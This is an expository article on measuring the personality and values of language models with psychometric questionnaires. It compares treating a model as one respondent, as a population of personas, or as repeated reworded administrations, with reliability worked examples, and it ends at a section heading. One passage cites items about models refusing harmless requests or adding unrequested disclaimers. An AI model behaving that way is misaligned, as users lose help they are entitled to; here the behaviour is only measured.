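# Treating a language model as a single entity or as a population when measuring its personality and values

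## How personality and values tests work, and how a language model takes one

Psychologists measure personality and values mostly with questionnaires. A respondent reads short statements, marks on a scale how well each one fits them, and receives a score for each attribute the questionnaire covers. Researchers have recently begun giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work.

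A language model's test results look like a person's, with scores for traits such as extraversion and values such as security. It is less clear whom or what the scores describe, because a model can answer in its usual voice or as almost anyone a prompt names. Researchers disagree about whether the respondent is the model, a character the model plays, or one administration of a reworded test. In the statistics, a respondent is whatever fills one row of the score table. Each row is a person when people take the test, but researchers testing a model have to decide what a row represents, and much of test theory depends on that decision.

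### Items and scoring

Each statement in a questionnaire is called an item, and each item targets a construct, the attribute the test is meant to measure. Personality tests usually measure the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability) and openness, which some tests call intellect. Gosling and colleagues (2003) describe this as the most widely used and researched model of personality, though not every psychologist accepts it.

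The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of items, includes a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with ten items per trait. One extraversion item reads "Am the life of the party", and the respondent picks one of five answers from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". This item is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, so "Very Accurate" earns 5 points and "Very Inaccurate" earns 1. "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less extraversion, so "Very Accurate" earns 1 point and "Very Inaccurate" earns 5. Under the IPIP scoring rules, the extraversion score is the sum of the ten item scores and ranges from 10 to 50. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) defend sum scores in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* on the grounds that, under a wide family of statistical models of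 how people answer, respondents with higher sums also have, on average, more of the underlying trait.

Reverse-keyed items guard against response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one option regardless of the item's content. Someone who marks "Very Accurate" on all ten extraversion items, five of each key, scores 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, the middle of the range, and so is not scored as an extravert. But Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that human averages on one standard Big Five test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, so a respondent who gives the same answer to everything can look like an ordinary person.

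The usual instrument for measuring values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has ten of them: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, arranges the ten in a circle. One action can serve neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, conflict. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read a brief description of a person and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The questionnaire never mentions values as such. *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors*, a study of job preferences, gives one of its security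 items: "It is important to him/her to live in secure surroundings".

Some people rate nearly everything as important, so Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, corrects for each respondent's average answer. One way to do this is to subtract that average from the respondent's score on each value. A respondent who averages 4.8 over all items and 5 on the security items gets a corrected security score of +0.2. Another who averages 3 over all items and 4 on security gets +1.0, and so counts as valuing security more, despite the lower raw rating. The corrected score shows how far security stands above or below the same respondent's other values.

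### True scores, error and reliability

Nobody expects a respondent to give exactly the same answers twice. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing and still the most common in practice, deals with this by splitting every score into two parts:

observed score (X) = true score (T) + error (E)

The true score is less mysterious than its name. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, define it as the average a respondent would obtain over hypothetical independent repetitions of the same measurement. It belongs to one respondent, one test and one set of conditions, and nothing in the definition requires a "real" personality behind it. Error is the remainder on a given occasion. Because errors average out to zero and do not correlate with true scores, the variances add across a group of respondents, and reliability is the share of the total that true scores contribute:

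reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

These variances are calculated across respondents. If a group's true scores have a variance of 9 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.90. The same test, with the same error variance, has a reliability of only 0.50 in a more uniform group whose true-score variance is 1. If the true scores do not differ at all, reliability is 0. If the observed scores do not differ either, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Reliability is also undefined for a single respondent, because there is no variance across respondents. Much of the dispute over how to test a language model concerns this ratio.

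Psychologists have run into milder versions of the problem when testing people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, use it to explain why laboratory tasks that produce the same effect in nearly everyone are often poor at telling individuals apart. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, separates absolute reliability, which is the amount of noise in a measurement, from relative reliability, which is the ratio above. A tester can still measure absolute reliability with a single respondent by repeating the test and seeing how widely the scores scatter. But judging whether that scatter is large requires comparing it with the differences between respondents. In Krajcsi's example, 30 milliseconds of noise is a lot when people differ by 5 milliseconds and very little when they differ by 200.

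True scores are not observable, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly. The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which requires only one administration of the test. For a test of J items,

α = J / (J − 1) × (sum of the covariances between different items) / var(X)

where covariance expresses how far two items rise and fall together across respondents. Here are four invented respondents and three extraversion items, with any reverse-keyed answers already flipped:

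| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The item variances are 2.5, 2 and 1, which add up to 5.5, and the variance of the totals is 14.5. The difference, 9, is the sum of the covariances, with each pair of items counted twice. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × 9/14.5, or about 0.93. If all four respondents had answered 4, 4, 3, every variance and covariance would be zero and alpha would be undefined.

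Alpha depends only on the average covariance among a test's items, so very different patterns of covariance, including those of tests that mix several traits, can produce the same value. Sijtsma and Pfadt therefore reject the common reading of a high alpha as proof that the items measure one thing. They treat alpha as a lower bound on reliability, which may be much higher. Their deliberately extreme example is a "test" that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three are almost unrelated, so alpha is near zero, yet each would come out much the same on a second measurement, so the reliability of the sum is close to 1. Less extreme cases are common. Schwartz reports an average alpha of only 0.57 for the ten values in the 21-item version of his questionnaire, and 0.77 in the 57-item version. He attributes low alphas to having few items per value and to having chosen them for breadth.

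Other reliability estimates require a second measurement. Test-retest reliability is the correlation, across respondents, between scores from two sittings. Schwartz reports that for his ten values it ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 among Israeli students after two weeks, and from 0.62 to 0.82 among German students after six. For four of the Big Five traits, it ranges from 0.62 to 0.75 after a year on very short IPIP scales. Parallel-forms reliability is the correlation between two versions of a test that ought to be interchangeable. With people, small changes of form seem harmless. Item order and the number of answer options generally matter little, according to the IPIP's guidance. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) applies the idea to language models by treating differently worded prompts with the same meaning as parallel forms. With language models, it is much less safe to assume that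 such changes are harmless.

### Validity and factor analysis

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. It applies to an interpretation of the score, not to the questionnaire itself, so evidence that a score measures extraversion in adults does not automatically carry over to other kinds of respondent. Reliability also limits some of this evidence, because a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability (Lin). A test with reliability 0.40 can therefore correlate at most about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured outcome.

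Convergent validity means that two measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs agree less. Schwartz checked both by giving Israeli students his portrait questionnaire and an older survey that asks people to rate abstract values directly. Scores for the same value on the two instruments correlated between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation), and each value correlated less with every other value on the other instrument. The difference was sometimes small. The two hedonism scores correlated 0.50, while the portrait score for stimulation correlated 0.49 with the survey score for hedonism.

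Criterion validity is how well test scores relate to something outside the test. In Schwartz's data, tradition values correlated 0.48 with religiosity in a sample of 200 Israelis, and hedonism correlated −0.35 with age among 5,867 Italians. Economics students also gave more weight to power than humanities students did. The last finding is particularly interesting because choosing a degree is a behavior. Questionnaire answers are self-reports, or what respondents say about themselves, and agreement between two self-reports is weaker evidence than agreement between a self-report and behavior.

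Structural validity is a matter of whether answers hang together in the pattern the theory predicts: five clusters for the Big Five, a circle for Schwartz's values. The standard method for finding clusters is factor analysis. It starts from the correlations among all the items and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, that would account for them. If people who call themselves the life of the party also tend to start conversations and feel comfortable around others, one factor can stand in for all three items. For a single factor, Sühr and colleagues write the relation as an equation, given here with a slight change of letters:

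answer to item i = aᵢ + λᵢ × factor + noise

The loading λᵢ is the change in the answer when the factor rises by one unit, and aᵢ is the expected answer when the factor is zero. In a sound extraversion scale, "Am the life of the party" has a clearly positive loading on the extraversion factor, "Don't talk a lot" has a negative one before the scorer reverses its answers, and both have loadings near zero on conscientiousness. Factor analysis relies on covariation across respondents, so it also cannot estimate loadings when the rows of the table are identical.

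Loadings also bear on whether a test measures the same thing in two groups. A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they come from. Sühr and colleagues regard this as a precondition for comparing scores between populations. Test makers fit a Big Five questionnaire to a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and Sühr and colleagues argue that a model's score on it does not mean what a person's score means until somebody repeats that work for models. Ye and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a construct in a language model is a systematic pattern in its responses, with no claim about an underlying psychological state. Even under this definition, a researcher has to show that the pattern exists and persists when the wording changes.

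### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads a prompt, the text the user supplies, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model adds one token to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Suppose the prompt contains "Am the life of the party", the five answers numbered 1 to 5, and a request to reply with a number. The model might give the five numbers probabilities of 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 per cent.

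A researcher who has access to the probabilities can score the answer as either the most likely option, 3, or the average, 3.25. This is exact and takes little compute, but it leaves out any probability the model puts on replies that do not begin with a number. The most likely number is also not always the answer the model would give in a full written reply. Alternatively, the researcher can have the model write many replies and code each one as a number. This is closer to what users see, but some replies are refusals or remarks that match none of the options. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities of the five options then depend on what that reasoning happened to contain.

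A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choices are. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, the probabilities in the example don't change. At 0.5, the probability of option 3 rises from 40 to about 56 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model picks option 3 every time. Test-retest consistency is then nearly perfect, but only because the tester has removed the randomness. Lin warns that this setting may be the least like ordinary use.

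The example fits classical test theory well. The average of 3.25 is the true score for this item, in this wording and at temperature 1, because it is the average that endless independent repetitions would give. With people, those repetitions are hypothetical. *Scale validation in applied health research*, a tutorial on checking questionnaires, observes that items could be exact replications of one another only if respondents returned completely to their earlier state after each answer. A language model does return to its earlier state if the tester opens a fresh context (the text the model has in view) for each item, because nothing remains of the previous answers.

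Putting all fifty items into one conversation is closer to how a person takes the test, but each answer then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. If the first reply is a 4 by chance of sampling, later replies may shift to match it. Lin argues that such consistency is a property of continuous text, not evidence of a trait. Separate contexts avoid this problem and keep the sampling errors on different items independent, as classical test theory requires. They don't help with the reliability ratio, because a single model has only one true score, however precisely it is measured.

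### Why the model has a character to begin with

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of books, articles and websites. That text has many authors, and a model fresh from this phase will continue a prompt in the manner of whichever kind of author the prompt suggests. In post-training, developers narrow this range by training the model further on examples of good replies and on human judgements of its output. They commonly do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that human raters preferred. Raters tend to prefer helpful, polite and agreeable replies, and after enough of this training the model writes in that voice unless the prompt suggests another. Most publicly available models have gone through both phases, and Ye and colleagues note that researchers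 mostly test these models.

A model at its default settings, with no character assigned, therefore answers a questionnaire as a recognisable sort of assistant. Lin cautions that it may endorse an item because raters rewarded agreement and socially desirable replies during that training, and not because of any stable disposition. The model still has the wider range of characters from pre-training. A persona prompt, which tells the model which character to answer as, can make it answer as a shy accountant or a boastful salesman for the length of a test, and each character can have its own row in the score table.

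## Three answers to the question of who is being tested

A researcher can score a chatbot as a single test subject or score each character it plays as a separate one. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws a member. Researchers had assumed one or the other in earlier studies, and they still use both approaches.

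In a review first posted in 2025, Ye and colleagues describe three approaches to measuring a language model's personality and values. Some researchers treat the model as a single entity, and some treat it as a population. Others take a hybrid approach, treating the model as one entity but giving it many versions of the same test.

### What each row contains

A researcher who takes the single-entity stance counts the model as one respondent and tests it at its default settings. The aim is to measure its default disposition, meaning the tendencies it shows when nobody asks it to be anyone in particular. An early version of the review gives "You are a helpful assistant" as an example of a default prompt. Although worded like a persona prompt, it only names the role that post-training has already given the model. Each row of the data is a model, and every model gets the same test wording.

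*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examines tests of sexism, racism and morality, explicitly adopts this stance and describes it as the usual one. Under this stance, a researcher can calculate reliability only by testing many models and counting each as an individual, because reliability is undefined for a single respondent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the practical companion to Lin's review, advises treating results from fewer than about five models only as descriptions of those models.

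Under the population stance, the researcher writes many persona prompts, gives the same model an identically worded test under each one, and counts every character as a respondent. The aim is to measure the range of characters the model can produce and its steerability, meaning how far and how accurately its answers move when a persona prompt asks for a given profile. Ye and colleagues describe the model in this role as a generator of agents, and validity then depends on how faithfully it plays them. If a model plays both a hermit and a game-show host with the same cheerful helpfulness, its scores are poor measures of either character, even if the questionnaire is good.

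Having a model answer as a hundred characters gives a hundred rows of data, which makes it possible to calculate alpha or run a factor analysis. But the researcher determines how much those rows differ by choosing the characters. A cast that ranges from hermits to game-show hosts varies more in extraversion than a cast of accountants. Reliability rises with the variance of true scores, so the same model and questionnaire will usually look less reliable with the accountants.

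In the hybrid stance, the researcher treats the model as one entity with its default character, but gives it the same test many times in reworded or rearranged form. Each row of data is one administration of the test. The researcher is measuring consistency, meaning how little the model's score changes when the test changes only in ways that shouldn't matter.

| Stance | One row is | What varies between rows | What stays fixed | What the researcher wants to know |
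|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-entity | a model | the model | default character, wording | default disposition |
| Population | a character | the persona prompt | model, wording | range of characters, steerability |
| Hybrid | one administration of a reworded test | wording, order or format | model, default character | consistency |

According to Ye and colleagues, the hybrid approach can assess both the consistency of the model and the suitability of the test for language models. These are hard to distinguish with a single model, because scattered scores may come from an unusually unstable model or from a questionnaire that no model answers consistently. Giving the same set of prompt variants to several models helps, because a poorly suited questionnaire should produce scattered scores in most of them.

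*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) creates 625 prompts from a single item in the Big Five Inventory, a common personality questionnaire, by rewriting four components of the prompt and combining the versions in every possible way. For example, "Is talkative" becomes "Has a lot to say" or "Is often chatting", and the answer options run from 1 to 5, from A to E or from I to V. All 625 prompts assign the model the same character, so the design applies the hybrid idea within one role instead of at default settings.

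Someone has to judge whether such versions measure the same thing. For example, a quiet person with strong opinions may have a lot to say without being talkative. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to grade texts, Kishore (2026) argues that a paraphrase that changes the construct is a different instrument. Loose paraphrases exaggerate a model's inconsistency, and near-identical ones hide it. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data.

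Tests based on the three stances may also detect different things inside the model. Ye and colleagues cite research on the internal workings of language models suggesting that a model uses partly different components to express values it learned in training and values it is prompted to express. If so, a model's default scores and its skill at playing characters are separate properties, and measuring one reveals little about the other.

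Researchers also disagree about goals. Suppose a model scores high on power values when a prompt asks it to play a dictator. Researchers who want models to have the same values in every situation see persona prompts as a kind of attack and would count this result as a failure, while those who want models to represent many points of view would count it as a success. Some in the second group see a model as a superposition of perspectives with no single disposition underneath.

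In Lin's view, a language model is neither a single participant whose repeated answers a researcher can simply average nor a population of individuals who vary independently. Researchers need to justify statistical methods built for either case before applying them to a model.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same questionnaire a thousand times at temperature 1, with one wording and no assigned character. The thousand slightly different score sheets are repeated measurements of one respondent, so this case belongs to the single-entity stance. In fresh contexts, the runs may be independent draws from the model's output distribution, but they all come from the same parameters and training. According to Lin, treating the runs as a thousand respondents is a mistake that makes confidence intervals much too narrow.

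*A validity-guided workflow* compares this to a reading experiment in which one participant reads forty sentences. The experimenter has forty observations but only one participant. The workflow counts the sample size in whatever units the researcher sampled or manipulated independently. In a comparison of several models, that unit is the model. In a study that rewords the prompt for one model, it is the prompt condition. When a researcher only repeats a test, it is the run, and the number of runs determines how precisely the researcher knows one model's average.

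Treating runs as people also gives strange results for alpha. When every item gets a fresh context, errors are independent, so the items do not covary across runs and alpha is near zero, even if the model answers each item almost the same way in every run. Sühr and colleagues tried to run factor analyses without assigning characters to the model, but the answers varied too little, even at higher temperatures.

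A repeated run sometimes just returns a stored copy of an earlier reply. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied language models that grade other models' answers and found that the service relaying the requests was storing replies. At first, 99.8 per cent of the repeated gradings were identical copies, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

Another unclear case is the same test in a different language. A good translation is meant to preserve the meaning of each item, so by definition it is a prompt variant and the study falls under the hybrid stance. But the scores can shift in ways that look like more than noise. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compares models' scores in several languages with those in English. It reports that extraversion on one questionnaire was on average 8.2 per cent higher in Russian, and that scores on one part of a perfectionism scale were about 9 per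 cent higher in Japanese and Chinese. The translated items may have a slightly different meaning. Russian text may also lead a model to imitate a different sort of author from its training data, in which case the language works partly as a persona prompt.

The effect of language may also depend on the character. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) scores matched conversations in English and Japanese for the Big Five, and finds differences between the languages only under particular combinations of assigned personality, role and style. Lin describes a cultural psychology study whose designers prompted simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English, so nobody can tell whether a difference between the groups comes from the assigned culture or the language of the prompt. Prompting both groups in both languages would have separated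 the two effects.

Whether differences in a model's answers between languages count as error depends on the claim. If the claim is about how the model answers its users in general, the languages are interchangeable versions of the test, and the differences between them are error. Russian becomes a fixed condition when the claim is about how the model answers Russian speakers, and the other languages are then irrelevant.

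The prompt "answer as a typical human" doesn't fit neatly into any of the three stances. It assigns a character, so the model is no longer at its default settings, but a single character doesn't make a population. When many models receive the prompt, each row of data is one model, and the statistics work as they do under the single-entity stance. The scores, however, describe each model's picture of a typical person.

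Models can agree with each other to a different extent about this picture than about the default. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) calculates, for each item, how much more models disagree under a neutral prompt than when they simulate a human. One interpretation is that models differ in whether they attribute experiences to themselves, and that this difference matters less when the question is about a human. The paper also tests an alternative explanation, that the human prompt reduces disagreement regardless of what the item is about.

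### Deciding which differences are error

Classical test theory puts everything other than the true score into a single error term. That is inconvenient for language models, whose scores can change with the character the model is playing, the wording of the prompt, the language and the random sampling of tokens. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, splits the variance in scores by source and lets the researcher decide which parts are signal.

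The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart. All other sources of variation are called facets. *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band* (Spring, Pittman and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the choice of object matters. Six epilepsy specialists rated how likely each of 7,872 short stretches of brain recordings was to contain a certain fast oscillation. With the recordings as the object of measurement, the reliability of the six specialists' combined ratings was 0.588, because they often disagreed about which recordings contained the oscillation. With the specialists as the object, the same ratings gave a reliability of 0.983, because some specialists were consistently stricter than others.

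The researcher then decides whether each facet is fixed or random. A facet is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the conditions in the study, and random if those conditions stand for others like them. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain-recording study with three laboratory tasks. The tasks are fixed if the researcher cares only about those three, and random if they are a sample of all the tasks that could have served the same purpose. A reliability coefficient therefore refers to a particular set of conditions over which the researcher wants to generalise.

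Whether wording is treated as random or fixed affects how the calculation handles interactions. In a model-by-wording interaction, for example, a rewording raises some models' scores and lowers others'. If wording is random, the interaction is error, because another acceptable wording would have put the models in a different order. Averaging over several wordings divides this error variance by the number of wordings. If the researcher cares about only one exact wording, the interaction counts as signal.

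Kishore illustrates the effect with simulated data, in which three language models grade 120 pieces of student writing. Each model grades every text five times with each of four wordings of the instructions, for 7,200 ratings in total. The ratings measure the texts, so the models are raters, not respondents. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model and wording was about 0.93. When Kishore also counted disagreement between models and between wordings as error, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Repeating the rating five times raised it only to 0.78, whereas four ratings spread over two models and two wordings reached 0.88.

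### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine that a researcher gives an extraversion test to many models, has each model play many characters, and repeats this with many wordings of the test. Every score is an average on a scale from 1 to 5. The default assistant counts as one of the characters. The analysis divides the variance as follows:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
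|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.30 | Some models score higher than others across characters and wordings |
| Persona | 0.60 | Some characters score higher than others, whichever model plays them |
| Wording | 0.05 | Some wordings raise scores across the board |
| Model by persona | 0.10 | Models differ in how they play the same character |
| Model by wording | 0.20 | A rewording affects some models differently from others |
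| Persona by wording | 0.05 | A rewording affects some characters differently from others |
| Residual | 0.15 | Three-way combinations and random sampling of tokens |

Under the single-entity stance, the researcher compares models at one fixed character, the default. Two components make the models differ there: the general differences between models (0.30) and the differences in how they play this particular character (0.10). The signal is therefore 0.40. The error consists of the model-by-wording interaction and the residual, 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The remaining components drop out because they shift every model's score by the same amount. With one wording,

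reliability = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

If the researcher averages each model's score over ten wordings, the error shrinks to 0.035 and reliability rises to 0.40 / 0.435, or about 0.92.

These figures assume that all the models receive the same wordings. If each model's score comes from a different study with its own wording, the wording component and the persona-by-wording interaction no longer cancel. The error grows to 0.45, and reliability with one wording per model falls to 0.40 / 0.85, or 0.47.

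The figures also apply only to the default character. Suppose the researcher wants to claim that one model is more extraverted than another whatever character they play, but has tested only the default. The model-by-persona component then counts as error instead of signal, and reliability with one wording is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Adding wordings would raise reliability, but never above 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, because it wouldn't reduce the model-by-persona component. To get past that limit, the researcher would have to test more characters.

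Anand found the same kind of ceiling in benchmarks where a language model grades other models' answers. With a single grader, adding questions cannot raise reliability past a limit set by how much graders disagree about which models are better. For the MT-Bench benchmark, that limit was 0.60 when Anand generalised over nine graders and about 0.80 over the six most current ones.

Under the population stance, the researcher keeps one model and compares the characters it plays. The signal is now the persona component plus the model-by-persona interaction, 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. The general differences between models drop out, since there is only one model. The error is the persona-by-wording interaction plus the residual, 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. With one wording,

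reliability = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) = 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

The questionnaire and the variance components are the same as before, but reliability is 0.78 instead of 0.53. In this example, characters differ more than models do, and rewording the test changes their order less. High reliability across role-played characters therefore does not guarantee that the test can rank chatbots at their default settings.

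Under the hybrid stance, there is one model with one character, so no differences between models or characters remain to serve as signal. The model has no reliability ratio. Its scores still vary from one wording to the next, and every component that involves wording contributes, along with the residual:

variance = 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.45

spread (standard deviation) = √0.45 ≈ 0.67 points

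If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that averages 3.4 would score between about 2.7 and 4.1 on two thirds of the wordings. The standard deviation of true scores across models at their default settings is √0.40, or 0.63 points, so rewording the test changes the score about as much as switching to another model. Averaging over ten wordings reduces the uncertainty in the model's mean score to about 0.21 points.

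Repeating the test would hide most of this. Suppose that 0.10 of the residual is random sampling and the other 0.05 is a lasting three-way interaction. If a researcher gave every model the same wording twice, at default settings, and correlated the two sets of scores, the test-retest reliability would be 0.65 / 0.75, or 0.87. The effects of that wording recur in both runs, so they count as signal.

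A researcher can also measure the wordings themselves by giving one model each wording repeatedly. Of the total variance of 0.45, 0.10 comes from random sampling and the other 0.35 would count as signal, so reliability would again be about 0.78 (0.35 / 0.45). In the population stance, this figure meant that the test could tell characters apart fairly well, but here it would mean that the model is inconsistent, because rewording the test dependably changes its score. A claim that a personality test "is reliable" for language models is therefore incomplete without a statement of who or what the respondents are.

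## Each model as one respondent: reliability at default settings

To test a model at its default settings, a researcher usually sends it one questionnaire item at a time, each in a fresh conversation, with instructions that explain how to answer but assign no character. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this with 25 models from 17 developers. Each request contained one statement, a five-point scale and minimal instructions on the reply format. Contreras put every statement to every model 30 times at temperature 1 and averaged the 30 answers to get the model's score on that item. Averaging the items for each trait then gives each model one score per trait, which reduces about 258,000 replies to 25 rows of scores, one per model.

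The repetitions make each row more precise. In the earlier example of a model whose answers to one item average 3.25, single replies have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The average of 30 replies has a standard error of about 0.18 points, and the average across ten such items has one of about 0.06. Where developers expose the answer probabilities, the average can be calculated exactly without repetition. This was possible for seven of the 25 models, and their sampled averages correlated at 0.999 with the exact ones.

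The procedure is older than today's chatbots. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five test to BERT and GPT-2, two early models without the post-training that gives a chatbot its assistant character. They turned each item, such as "I am the life of the party", into a sentence with a gap and scored whichever of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always" the model made most probable. Both models' scores were fairly typical of the roughly one million people who had taken the test. Every score was within 26 percentile points of the human median, with BERT at the 24th percentile for openness and GPT-2 at the 73rd for conscientiousness.

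Two rows are too few to estimate reliability. Caron and Srivastava also pointed out that a model might favour one of the five answer words because it is common in the training text. A year later, Sühr and colleagues reported that newer models often agreed with both an item and its reverse-keyed counterpart. Both observations suggest a model's score may depend on the answer options as well as the statements.

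### What reliability across models describes

With 25 rows, one per model, Contreras could calculate alpha for each of the questionnaire's five scales, and the results ran from 0.93 to 0.97. A model that scores higher than others on one item of a scale therefore tends to score higher on the rest. The values describe the questionnaire as used on these 25 models, and don't show how steady any particular model is. One erratic model would barely change alpha, and if all the models gave the same answers, the test would be unreliable however steady each model was.

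Measuring how consistent a model's scores are requires running it repeatedly. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, with three runs at each temperature setting, and expressed the spread of each score as a percentage of its mean. The Russian model GigaChat varied least. Variation was at most 20 per cent for half of the models, but exceeded 33 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4. Scores on two general personality questionnaires hardly varied, while depression and anxiety scores varied most. Some of the largest percentages came from scales with very low average scores, where even a small change is a large percentage of the mean. Each prompt contained a whole questionnaire, so the answers within a run were not independent.

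Reliability also depends on how much the models in the sample differ, and on Big Five tests they may differ very little. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. Contreras instead wrote items about behaviours known to differ between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. That probably helped produce the high alphas, although the scores were barely related to people's ratings of the models' behaviour. The two results are compatible because a share of total variance is not a reliability coefficient, and averaging over many items and runs can turn small differences between models into a reliable score.

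### Small samples and related models

The precision of a statistic calculated across models depends on how many models are included. A correlation of 0.68 across 56 models has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.80. Across ten models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.09 to 0.92, so the true relationship could plausibly be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

The number of models in a table can also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because developers release models in families that share training data and methods. *LLM DNA* (2025) summarised each of 305 models as a list of numbers, built a family tree from the distances between these lists, and found that models from the same family were consistently grouped together. Suppose 56 models come from 14 families of four, and scores within a family correlate at 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered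 samples, their average score is only as precise as the average of about 22 unrelated models (56 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)).

However, a model's family is a rough guide to how it answers questionnaires. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* places 50 models on the main dimension that separates their answers, with positions from about −10 to 8. GPT-5.4 is at 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro is at −10.3, more than half the range apart, although both come from the same developer.

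Researchers can check how much a result depends on one model family by repeating the analysis with each family left out in turn. When Contreras did this, most of the questionnaire's structure remained, but the verbosity factor depended largely on OpenAI's four models, out of 25 in total. Without those four, the similarity between the original factor and the new one fell to 0.61, where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

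### Separating a trait from a response bias

A larger and more varied sample would not settle what makes the scores consistent. If some models lean towards the high end of the scale whatever the item says, and others towards the low end, their answers to different items will rise and fall together just as they would with a shared trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how to tell the two apart. They describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

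xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and θᵢ is the respondent's trait level. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The response bias bᵢ is positive for a respondent who leans towards the high end of the scale and negative for one who leans towards the low end. The last term is noise. Reverse-keying an item flips the trait's effect on the response but not the bias's effect.

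Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Before anyone flips the reverse-keyed answers, a respondent's two averages are

forward mean = m + (θᵢ − m) + bᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ

reverse mean = m − (θᵢ − m) + bᵢ = 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ

The constant 2m has no effect on how the two means vary together across respondents, so their covariance is that of (θ + b) with (−θ + b). Multiplying out gives four terms:

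−var(θ) + cov(θ, b) − cov(b, θ) + var(b)

The two middle terms cancel, which leaves

cov(forward mean, reverse mean) = var(b) − var(θ)

The correlation r between the two means is negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive when they differ more in bias. If trait and bias are also independent, the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + r) / 2. At r = −1 respondents differ only in the trait, and at r = +1 they differ only in bias.

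The same two averages give an estimate for each respondent. Half the difference between them, added to the midpoint, estimates the trait, and half their sum minus the midpoint estimates the bias. For a model that answers 4 to everything,

trait = 3 + (4 − 4) / 2 = 3

bias = (4 + 4) / 2 − 3 = +1

This model's answers contain no information about extraversion, so its trait estimate of 3 doesn't mean that it is moderately extraverted. By contrast, someone who averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse ones gets a trait estimate of 4 and a bias of 0.

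### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

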